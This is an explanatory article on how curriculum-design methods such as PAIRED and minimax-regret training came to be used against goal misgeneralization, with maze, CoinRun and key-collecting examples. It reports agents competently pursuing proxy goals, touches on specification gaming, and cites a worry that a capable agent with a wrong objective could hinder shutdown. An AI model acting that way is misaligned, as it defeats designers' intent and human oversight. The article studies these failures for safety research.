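# How curriculum research from open-endedness and robustness became research on goal misgeneralization

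## Levels, regret and two ways an agent can fail

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent towards actions that bring in more reward. How well the agent performs elsewhere depends a good deal on the situations in which it practised. In the early 2020s, researchers developed methods that choose those situations automatically, to make agents more capable and more robust to unfamiliar conditions. By 2025, some researchers were recommending the same methods as a way to make agents learn the goal their designers intended, rather than another goal that happens to earn the same reward in training.

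### A mouse and its mazes

A simulated mouse from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the terms. The mouse is in a maze of 13 by 13 squares, with a wall on roughly every fourth square and a piece of cheese somewhere on the grid. At each step it tries to move up, down, left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and no reward for anything else. An episode (one run through the maze) ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or after 128 steps. In training, the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner.

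The mouse acts according to a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action in each state of the environment. Here the policy is a neural network. Its input is a complete map showing the walls, the mouse and the cheese, so the input includes the cheese's location even when the mouse walks away from the cheese.

The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ, 0.999 in these experiments, sets how much less. For a policy π in a maze θ, the expected return is

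V(π, θ) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. Since the maze holds a single reward of 1, a mouse that reaches the cheese on move number d has a return of γ to the power d − 1. Twelve moves give 0.999¹¹, or about 0.989. A mouse that never gets there has a return of 0.

A level is one specific configuration of an environment, such as a maze with its walls, starting square and cheese all fixed. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recounts that much work tested agents on exactly the environment they had trained in, and that the resulting policies did badly in even slightly altered versions. This problem led researchers to care about levels, and the usual remedy is to train on one collection of levels and test on another. In Procgen, a suite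 of video games with automatically generated levels, agents typically train on 200 levels and are then tested on the full range. Performance on new levels without further training is called zero-shot transfer.

An underspecified environment is an environment with free parameters, each setting of which gives one level. In the mouse's maze, the parameters are the wall layout, the starting square and the position of the cheese. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* for cases such as a robot that must pick objects out of a warehouse bin. A developer can easily specify that the objects may lie in any position, but it is much harder to say how often each arrangement will occur in a real warehouse.

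Training requires a level distribution, which assigns a probability to every level. The simplest method, domain randomization, is to fix the distribution in advance and keep drawing levels from it. The name comes from robotics. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, in the hope that the real world would look like one more variation. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. In work on curricula, the name covers any training on a fixed distribution of levels. The usual aim is to maximize the average return over that distribution, and rare failures have little effect on an average. Suppose the cheese lies in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000. A mouse that performs perfectly in those mazes and fails in the other falls short of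 the best possible average by no more than 0.001.

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes a curriculum as a sequence of distributions over the environment's parameters, adapted to what the agent can currently do. Dennis and colleagues named the automatic version unsupervised environment design. In a common formulation, a second program, the teacher, scores levels by some measure of their value for the current agent and supplies the ones that score well. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) points out that domain randomization is a limiting case of this scheme, in which the teacher gives every level the same score and so picks at random.

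### Regret

Low return is an unreliable sign that a level deserves more practice, because some levels can't be solved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not require an open path between the mouse and the cheese, and about 18% of their randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner had none. A corner square has only two neighbours, so two walls are enough to seal it off. Every policy gets a return of 0 in such a maze, so a teacher that selected levels for low return would keep choosing it.

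Regret measures the agent against the best result possible in the same level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. Here is the calculation for a half-trained mouse in three mazes, each with the cheese in the corner.

| Maze | Best possible return | The mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open: cheese 12 moves away, and the mouse takes the shortest path | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0 |
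| Winding: cheese 27 moves away, and the mouse gets stuck in a dead end | 0.974 | 0 | 0.974 |
| Sealed: no path to the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the mouse had taken 20 moves in the open maze, its return would have been 0.981 and its regret 0.008, so with this discount factor regret depends mostly on whether the mouse arrives at all. The mouse's return is the same in the winding maze and the sealed one, but its regret is higher in the winding maze, the only one of the two where it can still improve. Dennis and colleagues based a training method, minimax regret, on this property.

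The formula requires knowing the best possible return. For a small maze, a standard shortest-path algorithm can compute it. In complex environments, finding it would require an optimal policy, which is what training is supposed to produce, so practical methods use various formulas to estimate regret.

Regret also depends on the reward function. For the same steps in the same maze, a mouse that misses the cheese may have regret close to 1 under a reward for reaching the cheese and zero regret under some other reward.

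### Two mice with the same score

In a new maze, the cheese is towards the bottom right, 15 moves from the start. The top-left corner is empty and 12 moves from the start in the other direction. Two mice, both trained with the cheese in the corner, are placed in this maze. The first, the lost mouse, keeps bumping into walls and turning until the episode ends at step 128. The second, the corner mouse, takes the shortest route to the empty corner and stays there. Neither reaches the cheese, so both have a return of 0 and a regret of 0.986.

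The lost mouse no longer acts competently in the new situation, which is a capability failure. The corner mouse shows goal misgeneralization, because it finds its way around unfamiliar walls as well as ever but acts as if its goal were the corner.

A goal here is a reward function. The true goal is the one the designer intends, which for the mouse gives a reward of 1 for the cheese. A proxy goal is another reward function that favours the same behaviour in most training levels but different behaviour elsewhere, such as one that gives 1 for the first arrival in the top-left corner. Nobody trains the mouse on the proxy, but an experimenter can use it to score the mouse after training. The proxy score breaks the tie between the lost mouse, whose proxy return is 0, and the corner mouse, whose proxy return is 0.989. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked their own agents in this way. The check works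 only in what they call distinguishing levels, where the two goals favour different behaviour.

Real agents have behaved like the corner mouse. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper-right corner. When the cheese was then placed at random, the agents ignored it and went to the corner.

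Both failures can also occur in the same agent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested an existing agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order it did not know beforehand. During training it had shared the landscape with an "expert", a scripted partner that always took the spheres in the right order, and it had learned to follow. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they left the view alone and replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered round the obstacles as well as before but followed its partner from one wrong sphere to the next. Each wrong sphere reduced its reward, and the agent could observe these losses. It ended up with a reward far below zero, whereas an agent that stands still or acts at random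 in this landscape usually ends up with 0 or 1.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by an agent's behaviour and capabilities, and say explicitly that it doesn't require an internal representation of a goal. It does require behaviour that stays orderly in new situations, and recent evidence suggests that behaviour often does. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes, then offered each agent pairs of objects, a choice it had never faced in training. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, fitted to some of that agent's choices. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

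The difference between the lost mouse and the corner mouse matters most when someone tries to improve them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans with one learned model that predicts the outcomes of its actions and another that predicts how much reward each outcome brings. Better prediction of outcomes should make capability failures rarer. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Similarly, if the lost mouse gets more practice in harder mazes, all with the cheese in the corner, it may well learn to navigate. It would then behave like the corner mouse, and its return in the maze with the moved cheese would still be 0.

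### When the reward is correct

A badly written reward explains the corner mouse only in some cases. Suppose a designer notices that the cheese is always in the corner and writes a reward of 1 for reaching the corner. A mouse that runs to the empty corner then gets the full reward, and the mistake is the designer's. Safety researchers call this specification gaming, where an agent does well according to a specification with a flaw its designers did not foresee.

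The corner mouse's reward function was correct. It gives reward only for getting the cheese, in every maze, including the new one, where going to the corner earns nothing. Bengio and colleagues, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), make the same point about CoinRun, a video game in which the coin lay at the end of every training level. The agent received reward if and only if it collected the coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level. They add that the two faults can occur together, when a designer writes a flawed reward and the agent then generalizes badly from it.

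The corner mouse had no evidence to distinguish "reach the cheese" from "reach the corner". If the cheese is in the corner in every training maze, both goals earn the same reward in every episode, however many episodes there are. Shah and colleagues say that which goal the agent ends up following depends on other things, such as the model's built-in biases and random effects like its starting parameters. Rewriting the reward would not help, since it is already correct. A curriculum might help because it changes the levels.

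### Two research communities

Open-endedness groups study systems that keep producing new things worth learning from. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended, for a given observer, if its products stay both novel and learnable. A television showing random noise does not qualify, because it offers nothing new once the observer has learned what noise looks like. One of the paper's examples is AdA, an agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, with priority for those that offered the most to learn. Curricula are an obvious tool for this work, which is judged by what agents can do in unfamiliar situations. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2025) describes the aim as agents that generalise to new environments, unusual inputs and unfamiliar co-players. Safety groups start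 from the need to prevent harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It concentrates on misuse by people and on misalignment, which it defines as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. Safety groups therefore value strong performance in new situations only if the agent is doing what its designers intended.

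Open-endedness researchers developed curriculum methods to make agents more capable and robust. Safety researchers can use the same method, without changing its code, and describe it in terms of intended and unintended goals. The difference may lie only in the description, or it may extend to the levels researchers choose for testing, the failures they count, and what they can conclude when an agent finds the cheese.

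## A safety group's curriculum method described as robustness, 2020

On 3 December 2020, Dennis and colleagues posted a paper introducing a framework called unsupervised environment design (UED) and an algorithm called PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design). They presented it four days later at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Three of the paper's seven authors belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley that works on keeping advanced AI under human control. The paper itself is about robustness, specifically how to train agents that still perform well in levels their developers did not foresee.

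### Scattered blocks and sealed targets

Most of the experiments take place on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, where an agent has to reach a green target square. The free parameters are the agent's starting square, the position of the target and the positions of up to 50 blocks. The agent sees only a patch of five by five squares, so it has to explore, unlike the mouse described earlier, which has a complete map of its maze.

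Domain randomization places everything at random, so blocks rarely line up into walls. In *PAIRED*, a post on Google's research blog, Jaques and Dennis (2021) show that an agent trained this way can't find the target in Four Rooms, a simple layout with a few straight internal walls, because it has never learned to walk around a wall. Random placement could have produced Four Rooms during training, but this was so unlikely that the agent got almost no practice with similar layouts.

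The other existing method, worst-case adversarial training, lets a second learning program, the adversary, choose the levels. The adversary's reward rises as the agent's return falls. Researchers had used this method to train controllers that withstand disturbances. In a maze, however, the adversary can easily earn a high reward by walling off the target, and the agent learns nothing from a maze it can't solve.

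### Laplace, Wald and Savage

Dennis and colleagues treat domain randomization and worst-case training as solutions to the same problem. The developer supplies an underspecified environment, whose parameters are left open. An "environment policy" then takes the agent's current policy as input and returns a distribution over levels for the next stage of training. Domain randomization ignores the agent's policy, while worst-case training chooses the level where the current agent gets the lowest return. The parameters can also change during an episode, as in a sequence of pushes on a robot's joints.

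Decision theorists had long studied a similar problem, called decisions under ignorance, in which someone, like the developer of the warehouse robot, knows what might happen but not how likely each possibility is. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely and choose the option with the best average outcome, which corresponds to domain randomization. Wald's maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best, which corresponds to worst-case training. Savage's minimax regret rule, which PAIRED approximates, is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

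The rules can disagree sharply, as two invented cases from the paper show. Any return of 75 or more counts as a success.

| Policy | Average return (Laplace) | Worst return (Wald) | Worst regret (Savage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, policy A: 0 in both of two levels | 0 | 0 (chosen) | 100 |
| Case 1, policy B: 100 in one level, −1 in the other | 49.5 (chosen) | −1 | 1 (chosen) |
| Case 2, generalist: 75 in all five levels | 75 | 75 (chosen) | 25 (chosen) |
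| Case 2, specialist: 100 in four levels, 0 in the fifth | 80 (chosen) | 0 | 100 |

In the first case, maximin gives up a return of 100 to avoid a loss of 1. In the second case, each of five specialists fails in a different level, getting 0 where some other policy gets 100. Averaging favours a specialist over a generalist that never fails. Minimax regret picks the successful policy in both cases.

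The paper's first theorem gives conditions under which this must happen. Suppose every return is either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread within either group. Suppose also that some policy succeeds in every level where success is possible. That policy's regret is smaller than the gap in every level, whereas a policy that fails in a solvable level has a regret there at least as large as the gap. So a policy that minimizes worst-case regret succeeds wherever success is possible.

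The mouse's maze meets these conditions, since successes there earn between 0.88 and 1 and failures earn 0. The paper's own mazes don't, because they give a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) for reaching the target. Rewards for success can therefore differ by about 0.9, while the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. A minimax-regret policy could therefore fail in some long but solvable mazes.

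The theorem applies regardless of why an agent fails. If the cheese's position is a free parameter, both the lost mouse and the corner mouse fail in solvable mazes, and the theorem rules out both. Dennis and colleagues do not discuss an agent like the corner mouse.

They also prove a more general link between the two fields. In a finite environment, any reasonable rule for deciding under ignorance is also a way of choosing training levels. A rule counts as reasonable if it never prefers a policy whose best result is below another's worst, and if it ranks two policies as equal when they guarantee the same result. For any such rule, there is an environment policy under which ranking by average return gives the same order.

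### How PAIRED works

Since the best possible return in a level is usually unknown, PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its return instead. The agent that the developer actually wants to train is called the protagonist. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a level. In the mazes it places the agent, then the target, and then makes 50 moves that each put down a block. A move onto an occupied square does nothing, so it can use fewer blocks.
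2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play the level several times, separately.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. All three learn from the result. The adversary and the antagonist get the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist gets the same number with a minus sign.

An unsolvable maze now earns the adversary no reward, because both agents get 0 and the difference is 0. To earn a reward, the adversary has to build a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

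At first, the adversary gets the most reward from short mazes. Suppose the protagonist fails everywhere, the antagonist always takes the shortest path, and the limit is 250 steps. The antagonist and the adversary each get 0.964 when the target is 10 steps away, and 0.64 when it is 100 steps away. Once the protagonist can solve the short mazes, the adversary has to build longer ones to get any reward. Jaques and Dennis describe this as a search for the easiest level the protagonist can't yet solve, and it produces a curriculum without anyone having to define difficulty.

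The method's weak point is the antagonist, because if both agents get stuck in a winding but solvable maze, the estimated regret is 0 although the true regret is high. A NeurIPS reviewer of Dennis and colleagues' paper objected that the estimates would be systematically wrong, since there was little reason to expect the antagonist to be better than the protagonist. The same problem can arise with goals. If both agents had learned to run to the corner, neither would reach cheese placed anywhere else, and the adversary would get no reward for placing it there.

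Dennis and colleagues tried two ways of getting a stronger antagonist. One used the best performer from a population of agents, and the other used whichever of two agents was currently performing better. Agents trained in these ways solved shorter mazes than those trained with the original method.

How the adversary builds its mazes also mattered a great deal. In an alternative design, it went through the grid square by square and decided what to put in each. The mazes that agents learned to solve then had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the design in the list above. The researchers suggest that an untrained adversary of this type builds mostly impossible mazes, which all have zero regret, so it gets no signal about what to build instead.

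### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

The paper's second theorem describes where training would end up if all three programs learned perfectly. It assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and also that the adversary and the antagonist could not gain by changing together. Those two can then be treated as one player, whose gain is exactly the protagonist's loss. In a two-player game of this kind, an equilibrium strategy is also the strategy with the best worst case, by the minimax theorem of game theory. Because the players are competing over regret, the protagonist's policy makes worst-case regret as small as possible.

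Without the assumption about joint changes, useless equilibria are possible. For example, the adversary could always build sealed mazes while both agents stand still. The antagonist would gain nothing by learning to walk, since no maze has a path to the target, and the adversary would gain nothing by opening a path, since the antagonist would not take it. The protagonist would have no reason to move either. There would be regret only if the adversary opened a path and the antagonist also learned to walk. For an ordinary Nash equilibrium, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is true even if neither agent ever moves.

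A second NeurIPS referee asked how often the adversary and the antagonist coordinate in practice, and what training conditions that requires. The theorem doesn't cover this, and the paper acknowledges that several agents learning at once may never reach an equilibrium. The case for PAIRED therefore depends largely on its experiments.

### Longer mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and two forms of worst-case training. The first was PAIRED without the antagonist. The second drew agents and adversaries from populations to approximate POET, an earlier system that generates terrain for a simulated walker. They trained each method five times, using a different random seed each time.

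They measured complexity by solved path length, the length of the shortest route through a maze that the agent had completed. It rose steadily under PAIRED. Both forms of worst-case training ended up close to domain randomization, which can't raise the difficulty as the agent improves.

To test zero-shot transfer, the researchers put the trained agents in six new layouts. Every method did well in an empty grid, and worst-case training was noticeably weaker than the others in a grid with 50 scattered blocks. PAIRED's lead grew as the layouts became harder. These are the success rates in two difficult layouts that a person had designed, called Labyrinth and Maze:

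| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case adversarial training | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from ten trials for each of the five seeds, so PAIRED succeeded in 20 of 50 trials in Labyrinth and 9 of 50 in Maze. Trials with the same seed use the same trained agent, so the effective sample is smaller than 50. The two main results also come from different versions of PAIRED. The agents learned from regret in the transfer experiments, but for solved path length they learned from the ordinary maze reward, which worked better than regret. PAIRED's advantage over the older methods is still large, but even the best method failed in most trials.

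A further test used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied extra forces to the robot's joints at each time step, and the researchers raised its strength from a tenth of the robot's own to equal strength over 300 rounds of training. Once the worst-case adversary was as strong as the robot, it made the task impossible, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible. When the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction, the robots trained with PAIRED earned more reward than those trained with the worst-case adversary.

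Jaques and Dennis report that agents trained with an improved version of PAIRED, which built practice websites instead of mazes, completed 75% of a standard set of web tasks, four times the rate achieved with the best competing curriculum. But in a later paper, Dennis, Vinitsky and Rocktaschel wrote that various challenges hindered PAIRED's practical performance, and that the leading methods now worked by selecting and modifying levels instead.

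### Safety authors, robustness claims

The paper lists Berkeley AI Research and Google as affiliations and does not mention CHAI. The omission means little, because CHAI had its offices inside the Berkeley lab, according to Russell (2020) in *Progress Report 2020*. The paper's co-authors include Stuart Russell, CHAI's faculty director, and Andrew Critch, who had taught a Berkeley course with Russell in 2018 on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence. The funding was a gift from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on threats to humanity's survival, and Google covered the cost of computation. Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, is among those thanked for discussions.

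CHAI publicly treated the work as its own. In October 2020, CHAI (2020) listed the paper among seven by its researchers that NeurIPS had accepted, and its summary of the paper begins with robustness and transfer learning. When the magazine *Science* covered the method the following year, CHAI (2021) announced the article as coverage of CHAI research on "self-teaching AI".

The impact statement, a section on possible social effects, comes closest to safety researchers' concerns. Dennis and colleagues write there that many risks come from a system "acting unexpectedly in a situation the designer had not considered", and hope that automatically generated levels will reveal such cases before deployment. They add that continued work could help make the main effects of AI systems the intended ones. Both mice fit this description, since a designer would be surprised to see either miss the cheese,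 and Dennis and colleagues do not distinguish clumsy unexpected behaviour from skilful.

It is unclear from CHAI's publication policy why the paper uses the language of robustness. Russell writes that the centre aimed most of its papers at selective mainstream conferences so that its ideas would reach beyond a small safety community. But in the same report he also lists openness about wanting to reduce risk, including in published research, as a way to make that motive respectable. Robustness was in any case a safety topic at CHAI. An earlier paper by Dennis, Russell and others had shown that agents which seemed robust in other tests could fail badly against an opponent trained to beat them. Russell presents that paper as a demonstration that "AI systems which seem reliable may harbor serious failure modes".

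Two weeks before the PAIRED paper appeared, Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten fields by how much they directly help prevent AI from causing catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Critch gave robustness to changed conditions 1 out of 10, arguing that progress would mostly help companies deploy AI sooner and that researchers in the field seldom think about how society will use what they build. The post presents these as personal views about the whole field, not PAIRED in particular.

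In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the first reason. He argued that if companies weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, then making reliability easier to achieve should make the systems they deploy more reliable. Critch replied that reliability dominates deployment decisions so much that progress on it mostly leads companies to deploy sooner. Christiano also described the field's aim broadly, as testing whether a system will keep some property in conditions that nobody can test during training. That property could be pursuing the intended goal, so under this definition goal misgeneralization is a robustness problem, and a method like PAIRED could be relevant to it.

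The PAIRED experiments test a narrower property, how well agents perform. In the mazes, a trial counts as a success if the agent reaches the green square. The success rate doesn't distinguish agents that wandered in circles from agents that walked efficiently to the wrong place, and the 30 failed trials in Labyrinth could include both. For the hopping robot, the only score is total reward. None of the tests scores agents on a proxy goal, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues later did with their mice. The training levels also gave agents little reason to learn a proxy goal, at least under domain randomization, which placed the target at random so that no single location could stand in for it as the corner did for the cheese.

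By May 2022, CHAI was calling the same property, transfer to unfamiliar levels, "an invaluable asset to safety" in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, a short notice about a later UED algorithm. CHAI added that UED gives designers more control over an agent's final policy, because they can control the levels it trains on.

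## Safety researchers name and measure the pursuit of wrong goals, 2018 to 2022

Safety researchers had begun to distinguish two kinds of robustness failure before PAIRED appeared. In February 2018, Paul Christiano separated benign failures, like the lost mouse's, from malign failures, like the corner mouse's, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. He cared more about malign failures because they systematically favour whatever unintended goals AI systems tend to have.

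As one remedy, Christiano suggested training an adversary to search for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, then training the system on those inputs. PAIRED's adversary works similarly in mazes, although it looks for regret of any kind. Christiano's main reservation was that an adversary can miss some failures however hard it searches.

### When more robustness is worse

Researchers usually measure robustness as a single number, the difference between a system's performance in training and in new situations. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed two axes instead, capabilities and alignment, and matched failures along them to Christiano's categories of benign and malign failure. Mikulik wrote that "more robustness is not always a good thing" and suggested that total confusion would be preferable for some systems, since a capable agent with the wrong objective might hinder people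 who try to shut it down.

Mikulik acknowledged there was no obvious way to measure either axis. In the comments, a reader suggested inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour in new situations, then counting the training steps a new agent would need to match the original agent's score on it. A high count would suggest that the original agent had kept its skills, whatever goal it was pursuing.

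The axes soon became known as capability robustness and objective robustness. Langosco and colleagues trace the phrase "objective robustness failure" to a 2020 post by Evan Hubinger, who had helped develop Mikulik's idea.

### Two proposals from September 2019

Hubinger and Matthew Barnett, writing three days apart, proposed experiments that would deliberately produce the more dangerous failure. Hubinger's agent would learn to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marked the end. It would then face a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. Getting lost would be a capability failure, but reaching the arrow would show that the agent had kept its skills and learned the wrong goal. The end of the maze is the true goal here and the arrow is the proxy, the reverse of the experiment with the mouse and its cheese, where the object was the goal and the place was the proxy. The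 same route could therefore be a success in one experiment and a failure in the other, depending on what the designer intended.

Barnett's agent would collect keys, use them to open chests, and receive a reward for each chest. In training, chests would be plentiful and keys scarce, so an agent that simply gathered keys would do well. In the test, keys would be plentiful and chests scarce. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which was useful when food was scarce. To tell which goal the agent had learned, Barnett suggested comparing it with two hand-written programs, one ideal for collecting keys and one ideal for opening chests.

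### Coins, cheese and keys

Koch, Langosco and colleagues reported results from experiments of this kind in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021). The group had formed through the AI Safety Camp, a research programme. It published the final paper in 2022 at ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, and by then called the problem "goal misgeneralization", a name Rohin Shah had proposed.

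The main experiments used modified Procgen games. In each, the source of reward coincided with another feature during training but not in the test levels.

| Experiment | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in any reachable place | Ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper-right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
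| Maze with coloured objects | A yellow diagonal line, placed at random | A red diagonal line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 runs) |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

A reward for reaching a yellow line is consistent with a preference for either yellow things or lines. Langosco and colleagues point out that choosing the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designer meant lines. In the game of keys and chests, collecting keys never matched the reward exactly, because a key earned nothing until the agent used it to open a chest. The agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

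Langosco and colleagues also examined the CoinRun agent's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, the actor kept running right and went through it, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Apparently, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, so the agent had two different proxies. The researchers conclude that an actor could pursue a wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true one.

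In the slides for their ICML talk, Langosco and colleagues compare this agent with their example of a capability failure, an agent whose view of the game they had corrupted by changing the contrast. In the paper, they count an agent that dies or gets stuck as a capability failure, and one that misses the coin and reaches the end as goal misgeneralization. But they counted capability failures in the training levels and goal misgeneralization in levels with moved coins, so the two counts are not a breakdown of failures in a single test.

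### A formula for goal-directed behaviour

Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition, based on an earlier framework that compares two explanations of a path τ taken by a policy. In one explanation, the policy is an agent pursuing some goal R. In the other, it is a "device" that responds to what it observes according to some rule d, without any goal. Each explanation gets a probability:

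p_agent(τ) = sum over goals R of P(R) × P(τ given R)

p_device(τ) = sum over rules d of P(d) × P(τ given d)

Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward is low in the new situation and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid where every accessible square was a possible goal. They generated paths to imitate each type of behaviour. The shortest path to the square where the goal used to be had a probability above 99.9% of coming from an agent. The probability was about 7% for a random walk that followed a memorized route only after crossing it by chance.

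The formula distinguishes a mouse that heads for the corner from one that is lost, at least when both are artificial and someone has listed every possible goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For the games, they inferred a plausible proxy goal from the agents' behaviour. Later critics questioned how far such behaviour justifies attributing a goal to an agent at all.

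### Two per cent of the levels

Procgen's developers designed its varied levels to make agents generalize, and Langosco and colleagues normally trained on 100,000 of them. This variety did not prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, because the coin was at the end of every training level. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as one of the conditions for goal misgeneralization, because an agent that sees too little variety tends to memorize sequences of actions and then acts incompetently when something changes.

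Varying the coin's position was much more effective. When the researchers placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably in the test, and raising that percentage helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds. Agents that they trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level then collected it wherever it was.

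The maze agent needed more varied training than the CoinRun agent. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the upper-right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions improved performance with randomly placed cheese, but the agent kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers because the corner no longer reliably marked the cheese's location. The results may differ from CoinRun's because a randomly placed coin can be far from the end of the level, whereas cheese in a small region is always close to the corner.

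### A definition beyond reinforcement learning

Shah and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, published a broader definition in October 2022. A model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does well by that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things of a model in the test situation:

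- It is capable of achieving the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal. Shah and colleagues added this requirement because they regard a model's inability to achieve that goal as a capability failure, even if the model competently does something else.

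Their definition also covers systems trained without rewards. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown variables, in which the model had to ask for each variable's value. When they then told it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first replied "What's 6?"

In another example from Shah and colleagues, only the episode length changed. An agent collects apples in a grid world while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. During training, episodes lasted 25 steps and monsters were almost always present. When episodes lasted 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept favoring shields over apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples. Shah and colleagues note that the agent trained on 25-step episodes had evidence of the true goal, since it had eaten some apples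 and had never earned a reward for a shield, but its training had never penalized it much for preferring shields.

### One agent in two vocabularies

The agent that followed its partner round coloured spheres came from a different DeepMind project, described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted agents that could learn from others within a single episode, as people do when they copy a recipe from television. They saw this as a possible route to artificial general intelligence through cultural evolution. They described their simulated landscape as open-ended, and used "robustness" to mean accurate copying, consistent recall and success in unfamiliar tasks.

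They measured how much an agent learned from the expert by comparing scores:

CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) ÷ E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) ÷ E

E is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout (A_full), absent (A_solo) or present for the first half only (A_half). An agent that ignores the expert has a CT near 0. An agent that follows the expert perfectly has a CT of about 0.75 if it forgets the route and about 1 if it remembers it.

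The training used an adaptive curriculum without an adversary or regret. The program widened the range of landscapes, obstacles and expert speeds when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75. An auxiliary training signal also encouraged the agent to track its partner's position.

A simpler experiment shows how a curriculum could affect what the agent learned. In a small, flat landscape without a curriculum, the agent learned to follow the expert and then to remember the route. Eventually it began to work out the order by trial and error, with or without the expert. Its reward kept rising while its CT fell towards 0. When a curriculum enlarged the landscape as the agent improved, the agent never reached this independent stage. Bhoopchand and colleagues saw this as preventing a collapse in CT. But Shah and colleagues say that an agent with a misleading partner should notice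 its penalties and explore to find the right order, which is closer to what the agent did in the independent stage. Even an independent agent might have copied a misleading partner, however, since it too had met only reliable ones.

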